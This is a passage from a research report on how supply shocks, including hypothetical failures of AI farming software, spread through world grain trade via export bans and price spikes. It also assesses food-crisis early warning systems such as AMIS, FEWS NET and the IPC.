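In the severe version of Scenario B, Indian farmers follow a wrong monsoon forecast and lose 5 percent of the crop, far less than the total loss in the simulation. But if India responded by banning exports, its customers would also receive no Indian rice. Unlike the countries in the simulation, they would not have to compete with India for other supplies, because India would still have rice of its own.

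Adaptation worked better when the simulation removed Ukraine's wheat crop. Most affected countries reduced their losses, including Lebanon, which bought about 71 percent of its imported wheat from Ukraine. Tunisia, Libya and Indonesia were exceptions. Wheat importers have more exporters to turn to than rice importers do, and Ukraine's share of the wheat market is smaller than India's share of the rice market.

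### How much responses add to prices

None of these network models includes prices. *Grain export restrictions during COVID-19 risk food insecurity* (Falkendal, Otto and colleagues, 2021) models a world market in which both sellers and buyers hold stocks. It starts with plausible harvest losses from bad weather, lockdowns and locusts, which together remove 2.5 percent of the world's wheat, 2.2 percent of its maize and 0.9 percent of its rice. It then adds year-long export bans by three major exporters of each crop.

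| Crop | Price rise from poor harvests alone | Countries that ban exports | Price rise with bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | About 10% | Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan | 70% |
| Maize | About 7% | Ukraine, Argentina, Brazil | 40% |
| Rice | Less than 5% | Vietnam, Thailand, India | 60% |

When importers also tried to build up their stocks, the wheat price rose by about 90 percent. The poor harvests account for about 10 percentage points of that increase, the bans for 60 and the extra buying for 20. The paper gives final increases of 100 percent for maize and 50 percent for rice, but these two figures are probably swapped, since extra buying should not make rice cheaper than it was with bans alone.

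Falkendal and colleagues also found that two bans together raised the price by more than the sum of their separate effects. A Ukrainian wheat ban alone raised it by 12.4 percent, a Russian ban alone by 29.1 percent, and both together by 45.8 percent.

Low-income and lower-middle-income importers in Africa and Asia were the most vulnerable. Many would lose more than a third of their annual grain supply and lacked the reserves to replace it. Reserves also mattered when the loss was domestic. Pakistan could cover a bad maize harvest from its own stocks, but Kenya could not.

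These results partly reflect the scenarios the team chose. Governments did not impose bans on that scale in 2020, and world price indices rose by 12 percent for wheat, 15 percent for rice and 26 percent for maize between January and October. One review calls trade policy the main determinant of how large a shock becomes (*The Global Food Trade Network as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026)). That holds when governments restrict trade heavily, but it doesn't show how often they will do so.

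The harvest-only result is a useful check on the severe version of Scenario A, in which the world loses 3.7 percent of its maize. If the price rose in the same proportion to the harvest loss as in this model, it would rise by about 12 percent. That is at the bottom of the earlier range of 12 to 25 percent, but grain stocks were unusually high in 2020 and maize stocks are lower now.

### What happens without any restrictions

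*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) does not model government responses. If a country's yields fall by 30 percent, its exports also fall by 30 percent, as in the third case of the three-country example. All the lost trade therefore comes from the initial shock.

Researchers simulated the worldwide collapse of electricity grids that Moersdorf and colleagues studied, and a nuclear war that blocks sunlight. The grid collapse cut most countries' food imports by 25 to 50 percent. Some African and European countries lost 40 to 60 percent of their wheat imports. The nuclear war cut most countries' food imports by 50 to 100 percent, because it did the most damage to northern exporters. The researchers regard these losses as a minimum, since governments would probably also ban exports.

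### How the assumptions affect the results

| Model | Can importers buy more elsewhere? | Stocks | Prices | Export restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkholz and Schweitzer | No | No | No | Yes |
| Baum and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, based on past behaviour |
| Falkendal and colleagues | Yes, through a single world market | Yes | Yes | Yes, chosen by the researchers |
| Jehn and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
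| Fosch and colleagues | No | Only as a fixed 1% tolerance | No | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes, from existing suppliers | Yes | No | Yes |

Models with fixed trade links overstate cascades because importers in them can't replace lost supplies. Baum and colleagues' results suggest that this matters a good deal for wheat but much less for a huge loss of rice. Leaving out stocks also overstates cascades, while leaving out hoarding or export bans understates the damage in a panic. A model can make both kinds of error, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

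Most of the network studies also begin with very large losses. Losing a quarter of a country's crop is close to the typical worst year in the harvest records that Jehn and colleagues compiled, and losing all of it is well beyond that. Even in the severe version of Scenario A, the United States loses only 12 percent of its maize. The simulations are more useful for showing which countries depend on which others than for predicting how much food people would lose. Fosch and colleagues describe theirs as stress tests rather than forecasts.

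Treating each crop separately is another weakness, because a country short of rice may buy wheat instead and pass the shortage to wheat importers. A model in *Conditional effects of cross-product substitution on systemic risk in multilayer food trade* (2026) therefore links the cereals, and it also includes reserves.

*Getting into the doughnut* (Paulus, Obersteiner and Ranger, 2025) reviewed eight food-system models, chosen as examples of the main types. None of them had people or governments respond with varying probabilities instead of following one fixed rule, and none could show a crisis building up from the way people react to one another. Behaviour under risk, such as panic buying, was almost entirely absent. The review concluded that existing models are not equipped to simulate a system-wide food crisis.

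Falkendal and colleagues' model, which was not among the eight, does include precautionary buying. But the researchers set the amount in advance, so the model cannot predict when buyers will start or stop panicking.

### What a model of an AI failure would need

Most of these simulations shock one country at a time, whereas a failed farming platform would affect every country whose farms use it. To simulate such a failure, researchers would need to know which software, positioning services and weather models each country's farms rely on. They could then choose a supplier, work out the loss its failure would cause in each country, and apply all the losses together.

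Baum and colleagues tested whether losing two crops at once does more damage than the two separate losses added together. With fixed trade links, losing Indian rice and Ukrainian wheat together did exactly as much damage as the sum. When countries could adapt, the combined loss across all foods was slightly larger than the sum. The largest difference came from removing the soybean crops of the United States and Brazil, which raised the loss above the sum by 12 percent of the world's available food by weight. Few pairs came close to that, and a software fault would be unlikely to destroy two whole crops. But if American and Brazilian farms lost a shared service, importers could not replace one country's soybeans with the other's.

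The model would also have to account for uncertainty about how long the fault will last. Suppose A's outage has a 70 percent chance of ending within a week and doing no harm, and a 30 percent chance of causing a loss of 12 million tonnes. The expected loss is 3.6 million tonnes, but a cautious government might hold back all 12 million from export at once. C would then go short while A waited to find out, even though A would most likely lose nothing. Simulating this would require weekly time steps tied to the crop calendar, whereas most current models use annual data and fix the loss at the start.

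Export restrictions could spread further than in the cascade models if nobody knows why crops failed. In the models, a country cuts exports only after it has lost grain or imports. After an unexplained software failure, an exporter with healthy crops might fear that its own farms were next and restrict sales as a precaution. This is less likely after a drought, because governments can see which regions are dry.

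Researchers could instead simulate restrictions spreading through news and fear, starting with Giordani and colleagues' estimates of how often governments copy one another's restrictions. They could test the model on the rice crisis of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020. It should produce a panic in the first case and only limited restrictions in the second.

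## Why do some supply shocks become food crises and others not?

Grain markets have had at least five shocks since the 2010-11 crisis. None tripled a world price, as the 2008 rice panic did. AI caused none of them, but they are still useful for judging when a shortage stays small, whatever its cause.

| Episode | Supply lost | Stocks | Export restrictions | Price change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drought, 2012 | US maize down 13%, world maize down about 2% | Low; maize ratio no higher than 21.5% | Hardly any on maize | Maize up about 25% from June to July |
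| Pandemic, 2020 | Almost none | High | On 8% of traded calories | Wheat up 12%, rice 15%, maize 26%, January to October |
| War in Ukraine, 2022-23 | Ukraine's main ports shut for five months; record world wheat crop | Wheat equal to about a third of a year's use | On 11% of food trade | Wheat up by about half in two weeks, then back to its pre-war level by July |
| India's rice ban, 2023 | No major crop failure | Large reserves in India | A ban on most white rice by the largest exporter | Thai rice up about a fifth within a month |
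| 2026 season | US wheat down 23%; world wheat and rice down 2%, maize 3% | Maize 21.5%, wheat 34%, rice 37.2% | No new bans on staples found since October | Grain up 9% in the third quarter |

The 2012 losses are relative to the 2011 harvest and come from USDA data. The restriction figures for 2020 and 2022 come from FAO and the World Bank. They are only roughly comparable because one counts calories and the other counts trade in all foods.

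### The 2012 drought as a test of Scenario A

The 2012 US drought is the nearest real equivalent to the severe version of Scenario A, in which a shared farming platform fails and the United States loses 48 million tonnes of maize. In 2012 the country harvested 41 million tonnes less maize than in 2011, and over a quarter less than USDA had forecast in May.

Chicago maize reached a record price of more than $8 a bushel in August 2012 and stayed expensive until the next harvest. American maize exports fell by more than half. Brazil had a record crop and briefly became the world's largest maize exporter. Ethanol plants and livestock farmers also used less maize, even though the US government refused to suspend its ethanol requirement. No major maize exporter banned exports, and by the end of 2013 the price was about half its peak.

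The shortage also stayed mostly within maize, soybeans and wheat. India had reopened its rice exports in 2011, and rice became slightly cheaper in July 2012 even as maize prices rose sharply. Countries where people ate mainly rice therefore avoided the worst effects. A software failure on American farms could have similarly limited effects, but only if Brazil's farms were not using the same software.

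### Three shocks with little or no lost harvest

In 2020 governments feared that lockdowns would interrupt food supplies. Vietnam stopped signing new rice export contracts in March but resumed normal exports by May, and Russia capped its grain exports for the spring. Harvests were good, stocks were high and oil was cheap, so governments had little reason to keep worrying about shortages. Much of the rise in maize prices came later in the year, when China bought heavily to feed its pigs.

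Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a larger shock, because it trapped more than 20 million tonnes of grain behind closed ports. Wheat prices jumped at once. But Russia kept exporting, Canada and Australia had large crops, and in July the United Nations helped negotiate a deal that reopened some Ukrainian ports. The World Bank's *Why open markets matter for global food system resilience* concludes that traders and importers adapted well, and that export restrictions made adapting harder. Those restrictions covered 11 percent of food trade in 2022, up from 3 percent before the pandemic.

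India's ban on exports of non-basmati white rice in July 2023 came closest to repeating the 2008 crisis. The government worried about El Niño and rising prices at home, although it held large reserves. Thai rice reached its highest price in 15 years. But India kept exporting parboiled rice, with a 20 percent tax, and made exceptions for some friendly governments. Importers bought more from Thailand and Vietnam without the huge tenders that had alarmed traders in 2008. Rice stayed expensive for about a year, until India began lifting its restrictions.

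### The 2026 season

The 2026 season combines a poor harvest with a blocked trade route. In November the World Bank reported that US wheat output would fall by 23 percent, to its lowest since 1970-71. That is a loss of about 12 million tonnes, or 1.5 percent of the world's wheat. Grain prices rose 9 percent in the third quarter, with wheat up 13 percent and maize up 8 percent.

Yet total grain supplies, which include stocks carried over from earlier years, were the second highest on record. The World Bank expected them to shrink by about 20 million tonnes, less than 1 percent. Supplies stayed high largely because of good harvests in 2025. FAO figures cited in UkrAgroConsult's *Global grain production to decline in 2026* show world cereal stocks growing by 9.5 percent, to 952 million tonnes, before the new season began.

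Much of the trouble in wheat comes from grain that has been harvested but cannot be exported. Shipments from Ukraine's Odesa ports and Russia's Black Sea and Azov ports fell below 500,000 tonnes in September, from 7.8 million a year earlier (Good (2026), *UN Sees Global Wheat Trade Falling as Black Sea Shipments Slump*). The International Grains Council cut its forecast of Russian wheat exports four months running, by 9.2 million tonnes in all. In November it lowered the forecast to 38.5 million tonnes but left its harvest estimate unchanged (Kommersant (2026), *Международный совет по зерну вновь снизил прогноз российского экспорта пшеницы*). Russian farmers may store as much as a third of a year's grain exports in giant plastic bags (Good (2026), *Black Sea Wheat Exports Slump as Russia Faces Grain Storage Crunch*). A long attack on grain-handling systems, as in Scenario C, could similarly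 leave stores full in one country and cause shortages in another.

By November the pressure had eased for every staple except rice. The FAO cereal index fell 2.8 percent that month as American maize reached the market, but its rice index rose 4.8 percent because some Asian importers were buying again. FAO's chief economist called the outlook "relatively encouraging" for maize and, to some extent, wheat, but not for rice.

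### Export restrictions since October

No wheat, rice or maize exporter appears to have announced a new export ban between the start of October and early December 2026. Russia banned buckwheat exports for six months from late November (Meduza's *Russia bans buckwheat exports for six months* (2026)), but few other countries depend on that crop. Russia scrapped its export duties on peas, chickpeas and lentils at the same time.

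India has eased limits on wheat exports but may restrict rice exports. It exported $69 million of wheat in September, the month after it lifted its ban, according to Business Standard's *A month after lifting of ban, wheat exports rise fourfold, shows data* (2026), though high domestic prices may limit further sales. Indian rice exporters warned in early November of possible curbs on broken rice (EconoTimes' *PTI Reports IREF Warning Over Possible Indian Broken Rice Export Curbs*), and the government was still considering a duty later that month. That decision is especially important because rice is the staple whose price is still climbing.

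Older restrictions remain. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, counts them each year. Its latest count, for July 2025 to June 2026, lists 18 measures by Russia, 17 by India and 15 by Argentina, together about three-quarters of the total (Calibre800's *RUSIA, INDIA Y ARGENTINA CONCENTRAN EL 75% DE LAS RESTRICCIONES* (2026)). The total was slightly higher than a year earlier but well below the 2024 record.

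### What separates the mild cases from the crises

High stocks helped in 2020 and again in 2026, and low maize stocks made the 2012 spike worse. But stocks help foreign buyers only if the owner will sell them and ships can collect them. India had plenty of rice when it banned exports in 2023, and Russia's unsold wheat is of little use to Egypt while ships cannot safely collect it.

The number of exporters in trouble at the same time also matters. In 2012 and 2022, other countries could ship more. Wheat supply is less secure in the 2026 season because the United States, Russia and Ukraine all have problems at once. The International Grains Council has left its export forecast for the European Union, Russia's main competitor, unchanged at 32.5 million tonnes for three months, so it does not expect Europe to fill the gap left by Russia.

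Energy affects food prices more slowly. Factories use natural gas to make ammonia and then urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, so expensive gas makes fertiliser expensive. Farmers who use less fertiliser harvest less the following season. The World Bank notes that in 2022 trade in fertiliser took longer to recover than trade in food.

Economists disagreed in 2026 about whether the war with Iran, which disrupted fuel and fertiliser shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, would lead to a food crisis. Arita and Glauber, in *Will the Iran crisis lead to another round of food price spikes?*, expected little effect on food prices. They found that the usual conditions for a spike (strong demand, tight stocks, a weak dollar and bad weather) were not occurring together. In April, however, FAO judged the risks greater than in 2022 and warned of a "perfect storm" if a strong El Niño followed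 (DevelopmentAid's *Strait of Hormuz crisis could trigger global agrifood catastrophe, FAO warns*).

A very strong El Niño did follow, and grain prices rose, but there has been no food crisis so far. In November FAO's food price index was still 17.6 percent below its March 2022 peak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Food Prices Extend Monthly Fall in November* (2026). It may be too early to say who was right, because farmers went without fertiliser they could not afford in 2026, and that will affect the 2027 harvest. FAO reports that high costs are already discouraging wheat planting in several countries and could shrink South Africa's maize area by about 10 percent. Expensive energy is not enough to cause a crisis, however, since oil cost more than $100 a barrel for most of 2012 and no food crisis followed.

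Whether large exporters keep exporting seems to best explain which supply shocks become food crises. They kept exporting in 2012, and their restrictions in 2020 were short. In 2007-08 and 2010-11 they restricted exports, and prices rose much further than the harvests alone would explain. Glauber also concludes from the pandemic and the war in Ukraine that markets soften a shock as long as governments avoid restricting exports.

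Counting export restrictions is a poor way to measure openness, because a minor exporter's long-standing tax on maize counts the same as a sudden Indian ban on rice. In the first half of 2024, the number of restrictions in force was the highest since records began in 2007 (OECD, 2025), yet wheat and maize were getting cheaper.

Eight episodes, including the three earlier crises, are too few to show which condition matters most. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, so at least half of the combinations do not appear in these episodes. The conditions also affect one another. Governments are more likely to keep trade open when prices are calm, so open borders may partly result from a mild shock. The episodes are not independent either, since Asian governments built larger rice reserves after 2008.

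The pattern is still a reasonable guide to what an AI failure might do. If only the American maize crop suffered and other countries kept exporting, the effects would probably resemble those of 2012. If a wrong monsoon forecast caused India to lose 5 percent of its rice and the government then banned exports, the world would face restrictions like those of 2023, but prompted by a real shortage. None of these past episodes resembles a fault that hits several exporters in the same month and could last for an unknown length of time.

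### How a price spike reaches households

A rise in the world price hurts a family according to how much of it reaches local shops and how much of the family's income goes on that food:

loss of real income ≈ share of income spent on the staple × world price rise × price transmission

Suppose the world wheat price rises by 40 percent and local bread and flour prices rise by 20 percent. A family that spends 30 percent of its income on bread and flour loses about 6 percent of its real income, while one that spends 3 percent loses about 0.6 percent. This estimate doesn't account for families who switch to cheaper food, or for farmers who may gain because they sell more grain than they buy.

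How much world grain prices affect food prices in poor countries depends on more than trade policy. Poor families tend to buy flour, maize meal or loose rice, whose prices follow grain prices more closely than packaged food prices do. A falling currency can raise the local price of imports even when the dollar price is steady. But in remote inland areas, transport is so expensive that local harvests may matter more than world prices.

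Food companies typically buy on contracts of three to six months, according to AsiaOne's *Global food inflation is expected to intensify as supply shocks pile up* (2026), so a shock in July may not affect shop prices until winter. The article reports that the price of a large loaf of unsubsidised bread in Egypt rose 25 percent, from 4 pounds in July to about 5 in October. Wheat prices had risen by more than 30 percent since the start of the year. A Cairo baker also blamed wages, electricity and yeast, so comparing the two increases may overstate how much wheat prices affected bread prices.

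The same article describes a parking attendant in Jakarta who earns 200,000 to 300,000 rupiah a week. A plate of rice, tempeh and tofu used to cost him 7,000 to 8,000 rupiah and now costs 15,000. Buying one plate a day used to take 16 to 28 percent of his income and now takes 35 to 53 percent. He has four children and says he has cut back on meals.

### Who becomes poorer

Governments restrict trade to protect poor consumers from high food prices. *Food Price Spikes, Price Insulation, and Poverty* estimates that these policies together increased global poverty slightly in 2008, by 8 million people.

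Insulating domestic markets from world prices protected far fewer people than it seemed to, because it also pushed up the world price. In some developing countries, domestic prices rose less than they would have without insulation, but in many others they rose more.

Eight million is small compared with the more than one billion people then living in extreme poverty. The figure is also a model estimate, so the true effect could be somewhat better or worse.

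The burden was uneven within countries too. Across 51 countries in 2022-23, the poorest households lost 23 percent more real income than the richest, according to the World Bank. This presumably compares losses as a share of income, since the poor have far less money to lose, so if the richest households lost 5 percent, the poorest lost a little over 6. The World Bank blames badly targeted government measures, including subsidies that some countries could not afford and then withdrew suddenly. But the figure doesn't show how much of the gap those measures caused, because any rise in food prices takes a larger share of income from households that spend more of it on food.

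Hunger can last longer than a spike in food prices. Wheat returned to its pre-war price within five months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, yet about 258 million people faced acute hunger in 2022, up from 193 million in 2021. Some of that increase came from counting more countries. Wars and the pandemic's economic damage also contributed.

Cheaper food has helped since then. The World Bank reports that the number of people severely short of food, a broader measure than acute hunger, fell from 837 million in 2021 to 779 million in 2025, while food commodity prices fell by 21 percent. The bank expects prices to rise by a total of 18 percent over 2026 and 2027, which would undo most of that relief. An AI failure in the next year or so would therefore affect many households that already have little room to cut back.

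### When food shocks lead to unrest

Expensive food does not reliably cause riots. Haiti's government fell over food prices in 2008, but many countries with similar price rises stayed calm. The protests that began in Tunisia in late 2010 coincided with rising grain prices, and people often cite them as an example of food unrest. Unemployment, corruption and police abuse also drove them, so we can't tell from them what food prices would have done alone.

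In *Potential Pathways and Solutions to Acute Food System Crisis in the UK*, Bridle, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked how a rich country might fall into a food crisis. In 2024 they consulted 31 experts from business, government, universities and charities, using a version of the Delphi method, in which participants answer surveys, discuss the results and then answer again. The experts chose a cyberattack, extreme weather and a major new international conflict as possible triggers for a sudden crisis.

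In the cyberattack case, shops cannot take payments, employers cannot pay wages, or deliveries stop. British supermarkets hold little spare stock, so shelves empty quickly. If the attack also affects electricity, chilled food spoils. Shoppers who see empty shelves buy more than they need. Whether that leads to violence depends on how hungry people are, whether they trust the government and what they read on social media. The experts also said the triggers could coincide, for example if an attack came during a bad harvest.

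The early steps have happened before. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped some shops taking payments in 2024, and cyberattacks disrupted the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op in 2025. None of these incidents led to food riots, so the later steps rest on the experts' judgement.

The study is more useful for identifying weak points than for forecasting. It gives no probabilities. The researchers found participants partly through their own contacts, and none of the workshop participants was an expert on cyberattacks. The researchers also asked interviewees to trace a path to civil unrest, so the interviewees would probably have described one even if unrest were unlikely. The crisis they describe is mainly a failure of shops and deliveries, which would frighten people within days, whereas lost grain takes months to raise bread prices.

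The experts' top 20 remedies included better social security, emergency payments to the poorest people and a government communications plan prepared in advance. Rationing and investment in early warning systems for extreme weather were not on the list. Monitoring the food system ranked last among seven measures meant to strengthen the whole system, although some participants said it could be important in combination with the others.

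## Which early warning systems watch the food supply, and how well do they work?

Governments, UN agencies and companies monitor most of the steps between a fault on farms and hunger, but no single system covers them all. The delays in this table are rough estimates based on publication schedules and past cases.

| System | What it watches | How often it reports | Usual delay | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
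| GEOGLAM Crop Monitor | Condition of the main crops | Monthly | 5 days to 5 weeks | Agriculture ministries |
| USDA crop estimates | Planting, yields, harvests and stocks | Weekly and monthly | A day to several weeks | Traders and governments |
| Plant health agencies | Crop pests and diseases | After confirming an outbreak | Weeks | Farmers and inspectors |
| Food and Ag-ISAC | Cyber threats to food companies | As threats arise | Hours to weeks | Company security staff |
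| AMIS | Supply, stocks, prices and trade policy | Ten times a year | Up to two months | Governments of large trading countries |
| IFPRI price alerts | Unusual swings in futures prices | Daily | Days to weeks | Governments and traders |
| IFPRI export restriction tracker | Export bans, quotas and taxes | As governments announce them | Days | Governments |
| FEWS NET | Hunger in poor countries | Every four months, with updates in between | Weeks to months | US government and aid agencies |
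| GIEWS | Crops and food prices worldwide | Every ten days to every few months | Weeks | Governments and UN agencies |
| HungerMap | How well households are eating | Daily | Days | Aid agencies |

### Crops

GEOGLAM, an international programme that monitors farmland by satellite, publishes the Crop Monitor, which combines satellite data with assessments from national and regional analysts to rate conditions in the main growing areas. The Crop Monitor (2026) issue of 3 December described crops as of 28 November, so a problem that began on 29 November would normally not appear until the next issue. At the end of November, conditions were generally favourable for all four crops it covers, but a very strong El Niño was likely to bring hot, dry weather to South Africa's summer crops.

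A sister publication on countries at risk of hunger draws on monitoring by FAO, the World Food Programme, FEWS NET, the United States, China and the European Union, according to *Enhancing the Uptake of Earth Observation Products and Services in Africa*. The EU's research centre began its monitoring in 2001 with a bulletin on Somalia every ten days, and its *ASAP* system now scans the world's farmland for unusually poor growth. These agencies share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it may appear.

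The Crop Monitor rates crops without forecasting tonnages, which makes its accuracy hard to measure. USDA does forecast quantities, but the accuracy of its forecasts can depend heavily on the month, as it did in the 2012 drought. In May and June that year, USDA expected a US maize crop of 14.8 billion bushels, 38 percent more than farmers eventually harvested. Its July forecast was still 21 percent too high. In August, after surveying farmers, it forecast 10.8 billion bushels, within 1 percent of the final figure.

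The early forecasts assumed fairly normal weather, and the worst heat came later. Maize prices had been rising since June, so traders were reacting to the drought before the official numbers reflected it. But one extreme year is not enough to estimate the average error, and in 2026 the June and October figures were almost identical.

Besides losing staff, USDA's statistics service suspended its reports for about six weeks during the 2025 government shutdown. In December, AMIS (2025) noted that several reports essential for market transparency had resumed. Other countries' agencies could not easily have replaced these reports, because many analysts use USDA's figures as their starting point.

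### Plant disease and cyberattacks

Plant disease has no equivalent of the Crop Monitor. The International Plant Protection Convention, a treaty with more than 180 members, requires governments to tell one another about dangerous outbreaks. But an exporting country that reports one may lose customers, so it has a reason to wait until it is certain.

Identifying a new disease also takes time. In February 2016 farmers in Bangladesh noticed wheat heads turning white. That spring researchers traced the cause to wheat blast, a fungal disease from South America. The outbreak affected about 15,000 hectares. Warnings can come sooner for diseases that scientists already track. In Ethiopia, researchers combine field surveys with wind and weather forecasts to predict where wheat rust, another fungal disease, will spread over the coming week.

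The Food and Ag-ISAC collects reports on cyberattacks from its member companies and public sources, and sends out warnings and advice. Membership is voluntary, and the group depends on victims coming forward, which can take weeks. AGCO, for example, described its November 2026 intrusion to regulators 22 days after finding it. The alerts go to security staff, who can disconnect a machine but have little reason to work out how much grain is at risk.

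### Markets and export restrictions

The G20 set up the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) in 2011, after sudden export bans had worsened two price crises. Its members are the G20 countries, Spain and seven other large trading countries. Together they usually account for 80 to 90 percent of the world's production, consumption and trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, according to Rural 21's *AMIS* (2023). Each government reports its crops and stocks, and AMIS staff make the figures comparable, fill gaps and try to remove political bias.

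AMIS can also call senior officials together in its Rapid Response Forum when markets look dangerous. The forum lets governments compare information and agree on a message, but it cannot stop a member from banning exports. Its record in three recent shocks is mixed:

- **2012:** The forum did not meet. In October, about two months after maize reached its record price, the United States Mission to the UN Agencies in Rome, in *United States, as Chair of the G20 Agricultural Market Information System Group* (2012), announced that markets were functioning and no meeting was necessary. No major maize exporter banned exports, so the decision did no obvious harm.
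- **2020:** AMIS urged governments to keep food trade open, and most export restrictions were short.
- **2022:** The forum met on 5 March, nine days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Officials from both countries attended, according to the Food Security Portal's *Extraordinary Meeting of the AMIS Rapid Response Forum* (2022), but its list of participants does not include India or China. Within two weeks Russia had suspended grain exports to neighbouring countries in its customs union, and India banned wheat exports in May.

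Denis Drechsler, the AMIS project manager, argued in Rural 21 that the system had passed its tests in 2020 and 2022, because governments imposed relatively few export restrictions and soon lifted them. He was assessing his own project, and good harvests also discouraged restrictions in 2020. FAO's *Evaluation of the Financial Support by the World Bank Group* (2017) found that AMIS had spent a World Bank grant economically and that users valued it because they considered its data reliable. Nobody seems to have tested whether AMIS has prevented any export bans, which would require estimating what governments would have done without it.

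The regular reports are too slow to calm a sudden panic. Wheat prices rose sharply in early September 2026 and fell back towards the end of the month. The Food Security Portal's *Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) Market Monitor October 2026* (2026) described both movements on 2 October, after the jump was over.

AMIS was still working normally in late 2026. Its market information group held its 30th meeting that November, according to the WTO's *Agriculture group meeting weighs trends in global food market trade* (2026). An FAO director told the meeting that transparency could not prevent shocks but could help avoid "unnecessary market reactions".

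The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) provides faster signals. The *Rapid Response Forum* page on its Food Security Portal refers readers to a warning system for excessive food price swings, which looks for clusters of unusually large daily price changes. If price rises above a certain size normally happen on 5 percent of days, chance alone would produce about three of them in 60 trading days. Seven or more would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time, so a cluster that size suggests something has changed.

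An alert of this kind shows that prices are behaving strangely but not why. It also works poorly for rice because rice futures are thinly traded. IFPRI's export restriction tracker, which it started during the pandemic, fills part of that gap by recording which foods each government has restricted and for how long. It can list a ban within days but cannot warn of one that ministers are still discussing. There seems to be no published test of how often the price alerts are false alarms or whether either tool has changed a government's decision.

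### Hunger

The United States set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985, after famines in East and West Africa. Every four months, its analysts project hunger over the next eight months. FEWS NET describes this as an "if-then" exercise. Analysts assess current conditions, make assumptions about rain, harvests, prices and conflict, and work out how these would affect poor households' food and income. They then rate each area from 1 (people can meet their basic needs) to 5 (famine), with 3 meaning crisis and 4 meaning emergency.

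This scale comes from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, charities and other organisations that also makes its own projections. IPC partners must agree on each rating, and governments often take part, though Sudan's stopped cooperating in 2024. The famine scholar Alex de Waal told Michigan Public (2025) that FEWS NET was faster and more rigorous than the IPC and, until recently, apolitical.

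FAO's Global Information and Early Warning System (GIEWS) covers a wider area in less detail. It maps crop stress from satellite data every ten days, tracks food prices and lists countries that need outside help. FAO and the World Food Programme also jointly warn about places where hunger is likely to worsen. They named 16 in November 2026 (Schoenthaler, *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*, 2026). FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026) lists southern Africa and Central America's Dry Corridor among the additions.

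Of the early warning systems, the World Food Programme's HungerMap relies most on AI. It uses machine learning to estimate how well people are eating in places without recent surveys. In a four-country pilot, it also predicted food consumption up to 60 days ahead, according to CSIS. The World Bank is using language models to find signs of hunger in local news. Kenya's drought agency has worked with American universities on forecasts of child malnutrition.

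*Predicting food crises using news streams* found that adding information from news articles improved on existing forecasts in 21 countries. But a model trained on past droughts and wars may miss a crisis with a new cause, and no one seems to have published a test of how well such models would predict one.

### How accurate are the hunger projections?

Researchers have studied FEWS NET more closely than the other systems. Two studies checked its projections against its later assessments of the same places: *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) and *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (Bertetti and colleagues, 2024). *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) did the same for Somalia, covering both FEWS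 NET and the IPC.

| Study | System | Places and period | Projections that proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backer and Billing | FEWS NET | 25 African countries, 2009-2020 | 84% |
| Bertetti and colleagues | FEWS NET | 24 African countries and Yemen, from 2016 | 78% |
| Seyffer and colleagues | FEWS NET | Somalia, 2017-2025 | 61.8% |
| Seyffer and colleagues | IPC | Somalia, 2017-2025 | 64.5% |

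FEWS NET's 78 percent accuracy is only slightly better than assuming that every area will keep its current rating. Bertetti and colleagues found that this assumption was right about 76 percent of the time, so FEWS NET made only about one-twelfth fewer errors. But assuming no change can never warn that hunger is about to get worse, which is the main purpose of the projections.

Backer and Billing found that accuracy drops sharply as hunger becomes more severe, which is when it matters most. In Somalia, both systems were right less than half the time when they projected a crisis or an emergency. *Five levels of famine prevention* gives an accuracy of only 29 percent for famine, but notes that a forecast of famine may bring in enough aid to prevent it, which would make a useful warning look wrong.

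Most of the wrong projections for Somalia were slightly too pessimistic. FEWS NET overestimated food insecurity in 26.6 percent of cases and underestimated it in 11.6 percent. The IPC's slightly better score is weak evidence that its projections are more accurate, because it usually projected less far ahead.

Sudden events caused some of the worst errors. Bertetti and colleagues attribute the 60 percent accuracy of forecasts for South Sudan mostly to outbreaks of violence that analysts could not foresee. In 2020 FEWS NET overestimated how much hunger the pandemic would cause in Yemen and Sudan. A large software failure would also be sudden, so FEWS NET's forecasts of its effects would probably be less accurate than the averages in the table.

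These studies all compare each system's projections with its own later assessments, so a projection counts as correct even if analysts misjudged the area in the same way both times.

### FEWS NET after USAID

FEWS NET's funding came from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025. The network shut down for six months that year, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online* reported that the network would move to the State Department.

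Restarting was difficult. Chemonics, one of the main contractors, had laid off more than 60 percent of its US staff and was still owed at least $100 million, according to Devex's *Will the world's next famine go unseen?*. The US weather and space agencies that supply FEWS NET with data faced budget cuts. Many of the charities that collect data for the IPC depended on USAID money, though the IPC itself does not.

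FEWS NET was publishing again in 2026, but with gaps. That summer it stopped reporting on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen. The State Department told NPR on 31 August that coverage of all three would resume in September. FEWS NET has not reported on hunger in Gaza since autumn 2025. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who now runs the charity Refugees International, accused the administration of not wanting to see the damage from its aid cuts. The department said coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost.

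Users can turn to the IPC or HungerMap when FEWS NET stops reporting, but both are imperfect substitutes. Seyffer and colleagues found that in parts of Somalia, FEWS NET had projected an emergency or famine in 20 to 30 percent of months, and the IPC in no more than 10 percent.

### Why warnings don't always lead to action

A good warning can achieve little by itself. The 2011 famine in Somalia killed about 258,000 people. FEWS NET had given timely and accurate warnings beforehand, according to research that Seyffer and colleagues cite, but decision-makers did not act on them.

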